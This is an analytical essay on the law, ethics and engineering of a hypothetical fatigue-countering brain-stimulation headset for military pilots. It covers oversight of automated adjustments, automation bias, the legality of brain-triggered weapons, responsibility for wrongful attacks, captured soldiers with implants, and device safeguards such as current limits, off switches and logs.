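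Military rules are stricter than civilian ones in several ways. Section 980 allows fewer exceptions to consent in research. Commanders must stay out of recruitment, whereas no general US rule keeps civilian managers out of recruitment sessions. Flight clearance has no equivalent for consumer products. Only the president can override a service member's refusal of an emergency product.

The biggest gap in the rules concerns devices classified as equipment. Much of a pilot's protection when she uses a brain-stimulation headset depends on whether officials classify it as research, medicine or equipment, although the current has the same effect on her brain in each case. Armed forces could close this gap by applying medical rules on consent, record-keeping and incident reports to any device that stimulates the nervous system, whatever its purpose and whoever pays for it.

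Another gap is that a US squadron can buy a wellness stimulator without evidence of benefit, which American rules require for treatments and European rules require for non-medical stimulators. This matters more in the military than for consumers, because a consumer who sees no benefit can stop using the device, while a pilot may be under orders to keep wearing it.

The military also protects neural data less than genetic data. Security staff must review how researchers will protect the data before any large-scale genetic study of Air Force personnel, even if the researchers have removed the names. The Air Force's guidance suggests treating studies of more than 500 people, or of special operations forces, as high risk. Its research rules require no equivalent review for brain recordings. Special operations forces are likely to be early users of neurotechnology, so researchers could collect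 brain recordings from the same people whose genetic data the Air Force guards most carefully.

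## Human oversight and legal responsibility

Most of these rules assume that a person can step in when a device goes wrong. Suppose the pilot's headset adjusted its current ten times a second. It would make 288,000 adjustments on an eight-hour flight, and a doctor who spent five seconds checking each one would need 400 hours to review them all.

Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, called for human control at all times over military brain-machine interfaces (also called BCIs). Nobody can maintain that control by approving each adjustment, so oversight has to rely on operating limits, a person who watches for exceptions and can stop the device, and a later review of the logs by someone who had no part in the mission.

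Watching for exceptions works only if there are few of them. If the software flagged one adjustment in a thousand, a crewmate would get 288 alerts in a flight, or one every 100 seconds, and would soon ignore them. Six alerts would be manageable, but the software could then flag only one adjustment in 48,000.

Stopping the device also takes time. If the crewmate needs three seconds to notice an alert and reach the switch, the headset will make 30 more adjustments first. If each adjustment is limited to 0.01 milliamps, the current could rise by at most 0.3 milliamps. Without such a limit, it could reach its maximum. Much of the control over the device in flight therefore depends on limits set on the ground.

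Designers can partly choose how fast the loop runs. Fatigue builds up over hours, so a headset could check for it every ten minutes. It would then make 48 decisions in eight hours, and a crewmate or a doctor on the ground could approve each one. A designer who wants a faster loop should have to show that the extra speed helps the pilot enough to justify giving up human approval of each decision.

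Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, takes a similarly broad view of AI-enabled weapons. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), he argues that the debate concentrates too much on the final moments of targeting. The outcome also depends on how people, machines and institutional rules interact earlier. His argument also fits the headset, because the most important decision about a flight may be one a doctor made a week earlier. However, when many people share control, each can blame the others after an accident.

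### Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

Someone who has the authority to overrule a machine may still not do so. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people and nearly 9,600 trials, participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

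Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without access when its answers were right, and about 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. The standardised difference between the two conditions (Cohen's *h*) was 0.81, roughly the gap between getting 70% and 30% of the puzzles right.

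*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* also reports that using the assistant made people more confident, even after errors. Wrong advice still did harm when people were under time pressure, in the second experiment, and when they received payment and feedback for each answer, in the third. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

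These results apply most directly to people who supervise the headset from outside. A flight surgeon who sees "fatigue: high" on a screen is much like Shaw and Nave's participants, because she can accept the reading or look for other evidence. The experiments suggest that an unaided human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The pilot receives a current but no answer that she could compare with her own and reject, so the experiments cannot show how often she would notice that the headset was wrong.

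Automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine, can also affect military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly distrustful of it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it does not show how training, such as a short briefing on supervising a headset, would affect the bias. The participants were also members of the public, so the results may not apply to military personnel.

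During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that their crews had learned to trust the software. The crews had formal authority over the missiles but little time or reason to doubt what they saw.

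One partial remedy is to test supervisors the way Shaw and Nave tested their participants. An air force could insert false fatigue readings into simulator flights without warning and count how many the flight surgeon catches. If she catches few, her approval should not count as a safeguard in the headset's safety case.

### How late can a person change her mind?

The pilot can stop herself, a form of oversight that nobody else has. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how long this ability lasts once the brain begins preparing a movement. In the last second before a spontaneous movement, a faint signal called the readiness potential builds up in the EEG. The team trained a computer to recognise it in each volunteer.

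The volunteers then played a game against the computer. They earned points for pressing a button at a moment of their choosing, unless a stop signal came first. The computer gave the signal when it predicted a press. People could avoid starting the movement only if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun.

A brain signal that predicts an action is not yet a final decision. A weapon that fired as soon as it detected the readiness potential would sometimes fire when the soldier was about to change her mind. The experiment has limits, because the volunteers made a simple movement and an outside signal told them when to stop. A pilot about to attack has to notice for herself that something is wrong, which can take far longer than 200 milliseconds.

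The team did not stimulate anyone's brain either, so nobody knows whether the headset would move the point of no return. The concern is reasonable because some Parkinson's patients make more hasty errors under stimulation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the same game with real and sham current and checking whether the cut-off shifts from 200 milliseconds to, say, 300.

### What meaningful human control would require

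Diplomats have never agreed on what meaningful human control means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one of the most careful definitions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons change, its behaviour should change too.
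- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the results.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at the last moment, since a well-designed system might remain under control without one. A person might also press the button without understanding what it will do.

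The headset by itself would track only one reason, that a tired pilot should be more alert. It would fail to track even that reason whenever a false alarm started the current in a rested pilot. It should also stop the current when the reason for using it no longer applies, for instance because her co-pilot has taken over.

For the use of force, the system that matters is the pilot, the stimulation headset and the aircraft together. Researchers could use a simulator to test the philosophical condition that this system should track human reasons. They could change one morally important fact late in an attack, such as by having a child walk into view, and compare the percentage of attacks that pilots abort with real and sham current. If stimulated pilots shoot faster but abort less often, the combined system tracks human reasons less well, even though a person still pulls the trigger.

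The tracing condition is harder to satisfy because it requires one person to understand enough of the whole arrangement, and the relevant knowledge may be split among several people. The engineer knows the algorithm but not the mission, which the commander knows, probably without understanding the algorithm. The flight surgeon may know the pilot's medical history without understanding either, and the pilot cannot observe the headset's effect on herself. An air force could fix this by training one officer to understand the whole arrangement, and by barring the headset from a mission until that officer has approved its use in writing.

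I think tracing is the more useful of the two conditions for an institution, because an outsider can check it. An inspector could ask the officer to explain what the headset does when a sensor comes loose, and what the pilot would probably do next.

### Weapons triggered by brain signals

Some proposed military BCIs would fire a weapon. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025, International Review of the Red Cross) examines whether this could be lawful. Its two examples are hypothetical but draw on feasibility studies. In both, a soldier with a neural implant remotely controls a ground vehicle armed with a machine gun.

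With an active BCI, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer recognises the brain activity and fires. With a reactive BCI, the computer shows him pictures of the surroundings at intervals of 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain reacts to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it, before he is aware of recognising it. The computer detects the reaction and fires at once. He can disconnect at any time, but he cannot cancel a particular shot.

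Koecke concludes that the active BCI is lawful and the reactive one is not. Her argument runs like this:

1. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The soldier does not become a weapon, since he keeps his freedom of action. But the gun cannot fire without his brain, so he becomes part of a weapon system, and the review has to cover him as well as the machine. He remains a combatant.
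2. Soldiers must be able to use the system in line with two basic rules. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
3. The active BCI passes, because the soldier can hesitate and look again. A man firing a rifle near a platoon may turn out to be shooting at a wolf that took his goat, an example she takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.
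4. The user of a reactive BCI can neither foresee nor veto the shot. Good test results beforehand do not make up for this, because the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians, and an obvious precaution is available: let the same soldier decide consciously.
5. The need for speed is no excuse. A ban would slow both sides equally, and an army that speeds up a battle by choosing this weapon cannot cite the speed as its reason for needing it.

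The evidence on errors supports Koecke's caution. She cites a 2017 US Army study in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare unarmed people as images flashed past. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. Suppose 100 people appear, ten of them armed, and the system is equally likely to be wrong about either group. At 12%, it would fire on about nine armed people and 11 unarmed ones. At 5%, it would still fire on four or five unarmed people. But assessing her fourth step requires a comparison with the same participants deciding slowly, which these figures do not provide.

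One weakness in her argument is that the veto is impossible only because her imagined system fires immediately. An engineer could make the gun wait a second after the brain's reaction so that the soldier could cancel. Schultze-Kraft's volunteers could change their minds because their bodies also took time to move after the signal appeared. A reactive BCI with a delay would lose much of its speed advantage, so armies might not want it, but it would not be unlawful for the reason she gives.

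The ban might also make things worse by leading armies that cannot use reactive BCIs to replace the soldier with an autonomous weapon. Koecke does not rule such weapons out, because she accepts that they might sometimes follow the targeting rules better than a human. Her claim that a ban would slow both sides equally holds only if both sides obey it.

With an active brain-computer interface (BCI), a soldier could fire a weapon by imagining a button press. This should not be treated as equivalent to pressing a button, because a soldier who is wondering whether to fire may well imagine doing it, and the computer could mistake the thought for a command. Whether an active BCI is lawful should therefore depend on how often it fires without a command, and it would be sensible to require a second, physical confirmation.

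Koecke concedes that other lawyers may reject one of the central steps in her argument by applying the duty of care only to individual attacks. States could then lawfully develop and buy reactive BCIs but would have to be careful when using them. William Boothby, a retired British air commodore and specialist in weapons law, takes a similar view of proportionality. In an earlier book, which Koecke cites, he opposed including it in weapon reviews because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. If he is right, her case at the review stage has to rest on distinction alone.

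*The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (Boothby, 2026) assesses how existing rules apply to BCIs that monitor or influence the brain, including thought-controlled weapons. Boothby also addressed the subject in *Synthetic Brain Technologies* (2018). Existing rules are an attractive starting point because they already bind states, whereas a new standard of meaningful human control would need agreement that states have so far failed to reach. But the drafters of the existing rules assumed a normally functioning human mind.

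The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, has been publishing a series of responses to the book. Its *Emerging Technologies* page lists posts on firing weapons through a BCI, hacking a BCI, human rights and the "brain fingerprinting" of detainees. The post on firing weapons covers both lawfulness and liability, which are separate questions. A soldier can commit a war crime with a weapon that passed its review, and may be blameless for a death caused by a weapon that should have failed.

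There is also a humanitarian case for some of these devices. Gielas (2025) argues in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, a post on the Red Cross's law blog, that two-way BCIs could blur legal protections but might also help soldiers tell civilians from fighters. A headset that kept a pilot alert enough to notice a school bus would help in this way, provided it had passed the tests of judgement and restraint described earlier.

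### Would the headset need a weapon review?

The pilot's headset does not fire anything, so it probably falls outside Article 36 as most lawyers read it. Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* discusses Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja's view that a soldier becomes part of a weapon system once electrodes implanted in his brain connect him to a weapon, because the two are then difficult to separate. Chircop and Liivoja distinguish such implants from external sensors. The pilot's sensors are external, and she can take the helmet off.

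Koecke prefers a broader definition from the lawyer Michael Schmitt, which covers all the equipment and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. The headset would still fall outside this definition as long as the aircraft can fire without the headset. But if a small design change meant that the missiles armed only after the headset classified the pilot as alert, the headset would be part of how the weapon works, and a review would have to cover it.

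Sharp (2022) goes further and argues that a human working with an advanced BCI could count as a weapon capable of an armed attack under the law on going to war. Koecke objects that treating a soldier as a weapon would reduce a person to an instrument. Her view also seems better for the soldier, because combatants clearly have legal protections and it is less clear what protections a soldier classed as a weapon would have.

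An air force could review the headset voluntarily. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, already reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Because the same reasoning would otherwise require a weapon review for coffee, a workable limit would be to cover only devices that automatically change brain activity while the wearer can use force. Reviewers would also need to know whether the same people fire on more unarmed people in a simulator when the current is on than when it is off.

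### What governments have agreed

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The January 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

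The headset would not meet that definition because it does not select targets. The phrase about human judgment is more applicable. A pilot who decides to fire is exercising human judgment in the ordinary sense, but the directive sets no standard for the state of her brain when she does so. The Pentagon could address this by requiring the same senior review for any device that automatically alters an operator's brain activity during the use of force.

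International rules are further away. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, had urged them to act, citing a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that had chosen their own targets and killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier.

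States at the UN talks in Geneva did not agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number of member states at 128. Because decisions need consensus, any one of them can block a treaty. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should bind states.

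Even a strong treaty would probably not have covered the headset, because the talks concern weapons that attack without a person's decision, and the pilot does decide. If diplomats adopt a requirement of human control, they could add a short clause stating that a person whose brain is being adjusted by a device counts as in control only if tests have shown that her judgement remains intact.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

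Suppose that in the seventh hour of a night mission, the headset classifies the pilot as tired and raises the current to its upper limit. A few minutes later, she sees four farmers unloading an irrigation pipe from a truck, mistakes the pipe for a mortar, and fires, killing them.

Investigators will want to know whether the pilot would have fired without stimulation, but they probably cannot find out. If simulator trials had shown pilots firing wrongly in 2% of such encounters without stimulation and in 3% with it, one in three wrongful attacks under stimulation would be due to it, since (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3, but investigators could not tell which ones. Stimulation would have to more than double the error rate to be the more likely explanation for any one attack. It makes more sense to judge people on what they decided beforehand, which the records can show.

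Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, describe profound gaps in the law on responsibility and human agency. Considering each person involved suggests that the gaps are real but larger for some than for others.

Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends it. If the pilot honestly believed the farmers were fighters, that would normally defeat the charge, whether or not she was wearing a headset. The case is harder if she suspected they were civilians and fired anyway because the current had weakened her restraint, but she would still have acted intentionally. The Statute excuses intoxication only if it destroyed the person's capacity to understand or control her conduct, and not if she became intoxicated voluntarily despite knowing the risk. No court has decided whether electrical stimulation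 counts as intoxication, and a mild current would hardly destroy her capacity, though it might reduce her sentence.

National military law also punishes carelessness, as Schmidt's reprimand for dereliction of duty at Tarnak Farm showed. A pilot could face a similar charge if she ignored a warning that her headset was faulty, but should not if she was ordered to wear it and had no way of noticing the fault.

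A commander who orders a crime is responsible for it. He can also be responsible if he knew about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute extends this to crimes he should have known about. Additional Protocol I refers to superiors who had information that should have let them conclude that a breach was going to happen.

UNIDIR has pointed out that commanders who can see data on their soldiers' fatigue will find it harder to claim they did not know about it. How much harder depends on how reliable the data are. If two in three alarms are false, a single alarm is weak evidence that a pilot is unfit, but an hour of consistent readings is much stronger evidence.

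This gives commanders a reason to avoid seeing pilots' brain data. They might ask for a headset that sends no data to the ground, or leave the screen switched off. Pilots also have good reasons to keep their brain recordings from their superiors. A reasonable compromise would be for the flight surgeon to see the data and send the commander only a time-stamped decision that the pilot is fit or unfit. The commander would then know what he needs to know and could not later deny having received the decision.

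Command responsibility is also limited because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the pilot made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, however reckless he was about the headset. He still has a duty to take precautions when planning an attack, and national law could punish him for neglecting it. This limit is probably the clearest gap, since the person who chose to send a stimulated pilot into combat may be more blameworthy than she is.

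The flight surgeon who set the limits might be negligent if she ignored the test results or left a known side effect untreated, but she would have a good defence if she followed an approved protocol. The First Geneva Convention protects medical personnel who work exclusively on treating the wounded and sick, preventing disease or running medical units. Tuning healthy pilots' brains for combat is not one of these tasks, so an enemy could argue that a doctor who spends her days doing it has lost that protection. Armed forces could avoid the problem by giving the tuning to staff who do not wear the medical emblem, while leaving a doctor with the power to forbid it.

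The International Criminal Court tries only people, so it cannot prosecute a company that makes neurotechnology. An engineer would be guilty of assisting a war crime only if she acted for the purpose of making it easier, and someone designing a fatigue headset is unlikely to have that purpose. Civil claims against the maker face the defence for government contractors described earlier. The maker's main legal exposure may come before the attack, through contract conditions that require it to disclose test failures and known faults.

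States have the fewest grounds for denying responsibility. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and it cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming an algorithm. Lawyers disagree about whether a pilot's honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law. If it does not, victims' families would have to argue that the state failed to take precautions because it used a neurotechnology device without adequate tests. Even then, they usually could not sue, because governments bring such claims against each other, and individuals mostly depend on voluntary payments.

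Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules on AI weapons to look beyond individual human intent, and the headset case supports that. Every defence above that depends on what someone intended or knew becomes easier to use when a device has altered the pilot's mind and several other people each understood only part of the device. A state could address much of this problem in its own military law by making it an offence to authorise brain stimulation in combat without the required tests, whether or not anyone dies. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the officer signed the authorisation and that the required tests had not been done.

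For that to work, someone has to preserve the logs. After anyone wearing a headset uses force, an investigator from outside the unit should copy the logs before the maker or the squadron can change the software.

### Captured soldiers with implants

According to Koecke, even a soldier whose brain is part of a weapon system remains a combatant. A pilot in this position who is captured after ejecting over enemy territory should therefore be entitled to prisoner-of-war status, and her captors may not punish her merely for fighting.

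The Third Geneva Convention lets prisoners keep their personal belongings, including metal helmets, gas masks and similar articles issued for protection, but captors may take military equipment and documents. A prisoner's flight helmet with brain sensors is arguably both protective gear and military equipment. Her captors would almost certainly take it and try to read the recordings inside.

Additional Protocol I forbids medical procedures on prisoners that their health does not require, so captors could not have an implant surgically removed in order to study it. If the implant could still control a weapon, the captors would have a legitimate reason to block its signal. A prisoner who used it to go on fighting would lose the protection from attack that surrender gives. Jamming the implant's radio link from outside would not necessarily injure the prisoner, but switching off a device that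 also controls epilepsy could. An implant that combines medical and military functions therefore puts its wearer in danger.

Under interrogation, prisoners of war have to give only their name, rank, date of birth and service number, and the Third Geneva Convention forbids torture and any other coercion to obtain more. Zarrilli (2022), in *Paving the Way for Mind-Reading*, argues that whether interrogators may use mind-reading technology on an unwilling prisoner largely depends on what "coercion" means. A painless scan might be allowed if coercion means only pain or threats, but it is forbidden if coercion includes taking information from someone who has refused to give it. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a right to stay silent gives little protection if an interrogator can read the answer anyway. Present devices cannot extract a secret from someone's thoughts,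 but a prisoner's implant might contain months of recordings that reveal her condition on particular missions.

The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to pay for prisoners' medical treatment, including any apparatus needed to keep them in good health, such as dentures, other artificial appliances and spectacles. This would probably cover an implant that a prisoner needs for her health, though the captors' doctors may not be familiar with the model.

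A military could help captured soldiers who have implants by preparing a short safety sheet for each type of implant, covering how to power it, how to shut it down and whether the wearer can safely have an MRI scan. It could deposit the sheets with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war, to be released only when a wearer is captured. Security officers may object that instructions for shutting down an implant would also help an enemy attack one. The sheet should therefore describe only steps that require physical access to the patient, and soldiers who might be captured should not be given an implant that has no such steps.

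## Engineering limits, security and neural data

A doctor can shut down a brain device safely only if its engineers built in a safe way to stop it. Three approved medical devices have many of the safeguards the pilot's headset would need. NeuroPace's RNS System is an epilepsy implant that detects unusual brain activity and responds with short bursts of current. Medtronic's adaptive implant does something similar for Parkinson's disease. The Flow FL-100, which the FDA approved in December 2025, looks most like the pilot's headset. It treats depression at home with a steady current through the scalp, but it is open-loop and does not read brain activity.

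### Limits on the current

Operating limits matter most because they still apply when the algorithm is wrong. The review *Transcranial electrical stimulation (TES) in human motor Optimization* lists the accepted limits for a steady current through the scalp as 40 minutes, 4 milliamps and a charge of 7.2 coulombs. Charge is current multiplied by time, so a session at 4 milliamps reaches the charge limit after 30 minutes. A headset that ran at 2 milliamps for a whole eight-hour flight would deliver 57.6 coulombs, eight times the limit. On present evidence, the pilot's headset could run for only a small part of a long mission.

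The Flow headset stays well within these limits, delivering 2 milliamps for 30 minutes, or 3.6 coulombs. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for the device, the company tests the current of every unit, and the app checks that users have not exceeded their daily and weekly limits.

A general cap does not guarantee the right dose for a particular person. According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026), the clinician's tablet offers only settings with an estimated charge density below 25 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A typical starting dose is about 0.5, one-fiftieth of the cap. The cap may protect brain tissue, but it still allows doses that affect mood or judgement. Medtronic's implant therefore also has the personal limits described earlier. Clinicians must base these limits on what is safe for each patient, according to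 the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for the implant's adaptive mode.

NeuroPace enforces its cap through the tablet's software. For the pilot's headset, a separate circuit should measure the current at the electrodes and cut it off at the limit, whatever the main software commands. *Pediatric stroke and transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a research stimulator that comes close to this design. It cannot exceed 1.5 milliamps or 20 minutes, and an independent meter continuously shows its actual output. Such a circuit would limit the current from a software fault or a malicious command, but it would not prevent unnecessary stimulation below the limit.

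### When the algorithm is unsure

The RNS System keeps its settings until a clinician reprograms it. The clinician can first test new detection settings on the patient's stored recordings to see what they would have flagged as seizures. An air force could test each new version of a fatigue detector in the same way, on recordings from past flights, before any pilot wore it. Locking the algorithm prevents unnoticed changes between versions, but if a pilot's normal brain rhythms look like fatigue, the locked algorithm will misread them on every flight.

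The RNS System also has an optional setting that adapts stimulation within tight limits. It matches the frequency of the pulses to the rhythm it detects, between a minimum and maximum that the clinician sets. Only four patients (2%) in the main trial used this option, so there is little evidence about how well it works.

If the implant cannot find a stable rhythm in this mode, it stimulates at a default frequency anyway. NeuroPace also tells clinicians that settings which catch seizures early will usually trigger many detections, and that this is acceptable. That makes sense in epilepsy, where a missed seizure can be much worse than an unnecessary pulse. A headset for a healthy pilot should instead default to doing nothing when its readings are uncertain.

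The nearest equivalent in an approved device is Medtronic's dual-threshold mode, which holds the current steady while the strength of the brain signal stays between two levels. A confidence threshold would instead depend on how likely it is that the pilot is tired.

That probability can be much lower than the detector's advertised accuracy. In the earlier example, 5% of pilots were dangerously tired, and only 32% of a 90% accurate detector's alarms were correct. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the pilot is tired by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19 after one alarm (a probability of 32%), 81 to 19 after two (81%) and 729 to 19 after three (97%). A headset with a 90% threshold would therefore need three alarms in a row, and probably more in practice, because successive readings of the same brain are not independent.

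A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that an algorithm makes with high confidence, which are a danger in conditions its training data did not cover. A separate check on signal quality would help, for instance by rejecting readings when a sensor has come loose. The headset should also alert the pilot when it has no reliable reading, because she might otherwise take its silence to mean that she is fit to fly.

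### Failures, indicators and the wearer's switch

The right response to a fault depends on the user's medical condition. When the RNS System resets after a fault, it stops detecting and stimulating. When a Parkinson's patient pauses Medtronic's adaptive mode, the implant returns to a fixed level of stimulation, because switching it off could bring the symptoms back. A healthy pilot has no symptoms to control, so a faulty headset should switch off and sound a warning. The RNS System also stops recording after a reset. That would be a serious flaw in a cockpit, because investigators would most want to know what happened after the fault. The headset's log should therefore have its own battery and keep running.

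Wearers need an indicator that shows when stimulation is on because they may not feel it. NeuroPace (2021) tells patients that they should not feel the stimulation, which usually totals less than six minutes a day. The Flow headset keeps its wearer better informed. According to Flow Neuroscience's *User Manual* (2025), a draft for the US market, the app shows the current rising and the headset beeps when the session ends. The headset also has a light, but it is on the front, where the wearer cannot see it.

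An indicator should also show when stimulation has failed. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation Battery Failure* describes a man whose psychiatrist found at a routine check that his implant's battery had died long before. Nobody could work out when. The pilot's indicator should take its signal from the meter at the electrodes, because crashed software might still report that stimulation is working. No indicator could show her whether the current was affecting her decisions.

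All three devices give the wearer some control. Flow users can pause the current with a button on the headset or in the app. Patients with the RNS System get a magnet that, according to the FDA's patient information, temporarily stops stimulation when held over the implant. A clinician can disable this function, but nobody should be able to disable the pilot's switch.

In the trial that led to Flow's approval, people who received real current reported trouble concentrating during sessions more often than those who received sham stimulation. That is tolerable for someone sitting at home, but a pilot could need to switch off the current within seconds. She would have to notice the problem first, and some of the DBS patients described earlier did not notice changes in themselves.

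### When stopping does harm

Stopping deep brain stimulation (DBS) can be dangerous for some patients. People who have had DBS for Parkinson's disease for many years can develop a withdrawal syndrome when the stimulation suddenly fails. They become stiff and nearly unable to move, run a fever, and do not respond well enough to drugs. The German Society of Neurology's guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* calls the condition potentially life-threatening, but notes that the evidence comes from a few case reports and small series.

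Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients After Cessation*, looked at 210 patients, 28 of whom had a stimulator battery shut down. Most of the 28 worsened only briefly, but three needed intensive care. The paper reports this as 1.4% of all patients, but the share of those whose stimulation stopped, about 11%, is more relevant for judging an off switch. The deaths listed in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* include those of two patients whose doctors did not replace an infected stimulator and one who got a replacement late.

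Psychiatric patients can relapse quickly too. In *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb of the internal capsule for treatment-resistant depression*, one patient needed hospital care after a battery ran out and suicidal thoughts returned. The patient took several months to regain the full benefit. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment of a severely mentally ill person* describes a man with OCD who forgot his charger on a four-day trip. His symptoms, including suicidality, returned over about 24 hours. Relapse is not inevitable, though, since the man whose battery died unnoticed stayed well.

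These patients all had a serious illness that could return. A healthy pilot has no such illness, and current through the scalp is much weaker, so a crisis of this kind is very unlikely. Her fatigue might return, however, perhaps during the approach to landing. Nobody has measured how quickly that would happen.

The change in current itself can also be unpleasant. Scalp stimulation sometimes causes dizziness or flashes of light when it starts. The Flow headset raises and lowers its current gradually, and the manual tells users not to take it off until the app shows that stimulation has stopped.

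The pilot's headset should therefore have two ways to stop. A short press would lower the current over about 30 seconds, while a long press would cut it immediately, in case it was burning her skin or disturbing her vision. After either, the crew should treat her as tired until they have reason to think otherwise, and her co-pilot, if she has one, should take the controls. The algorithm should also be unable to start a new round of stimulation shortly before landing, so that an automatic stop is less likely to happen during the landing itself.

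### A switch for someone else

A pilot who has become confused or overconfident may not switch the headset off, so someone else needs to be able to do it. Some medical neural devices already give people other than the patient some control. Flow's clinicians can monitor a patient's use and set the stimulation through a website. LivaNova (2023) supplies its vagus-nerve stimulator for epilepsy with a magnet that a caregiver can use to give the patient an extra dose of stimulation during a seizure.

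A parent who gives an extra dose of electrical stimulation is helping someone who cannot act, but a commander with the same control could remotely use it like a drug on a subordinate, whether or not she wanted it. Even having only an off switch gives a commander some power over her. If she relies on the headset on long flights, he could threaten to withdraw it, or leave it on when she wants to stop.

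A second switch should therefore only be able to stop the current. Starting the current or raising its limits should require the pilot's agreement and a doctor's approval before the flight. In an aircraft with two crew, the other crew member is the obvious person to hold the switch, because he can see how the pilot is behaving. For a single-seat aircraft, a flight surgeon on the ground could hold it, although this requires a radio link that someone could jam or attack. The commander doesn't need a switch because he can already order a pilot to hand over control or come home, and everyone will know that he gave the order.

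No one should be punished for using either switch, because a pilot who could lose her next promotion for pressing the button is not really free to turn the system off.

### A log that investigators can replay

The RNS System keeps a useful log, but the evidence in it is easily lost. The implant marks each detection and each burst of stimulation on the brain recording, so a doctor can see what the device responded to. When its memory is full, new recordings replace old ones, and reprogramming erases whatever it still holds. The manual tells clinicians to download the data first, but an investigator cannot depend on everyone remembering to do so.

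Limited storage is no longer a good reason to delete evidence during a flight. A headset with ten sensors, each taking 250 readings a second at two bytes per reading, would produce 144 megabytes of data on an eight-hour flight. A cheap memory card could hold the data from hundreds of such flights.

The table gives a possible log entry for one adjustment, in a version of the headset that checks for fatigue every ten minutes.

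| What the headset records | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | Entry 19, 02:14:30 UTC; pilot's code number; headset's serial number |
| Software and limits | Detector version 3.2; limits file 14, with the name of the doctor who approved it |
| Brain signal | Link to the raw EEG behind the estimate; nine of ten sensors in good contact |
| Inference | Tired, with an estimated probability of 93%; threshold 90% |
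| Limits check | Maximum 1 milliamp; 12 of 40 permitted minutes used; landing lock not active |
| Command | Raise the current from 0 to 0.5 milliamps over 30 seconds |
| Measured current | 0.49 milliamps at 02:15:00, from the separate meter |
| People | Tone and light on; neither switch pressed |
| Seal | Code computed from this entry and the previous entry's code |

An investigator with the raw EEG and an archived copy of the same software could rerun the inference and check that it gives 93%. The entry records the command and the measured current separately because a fault could make them differ.

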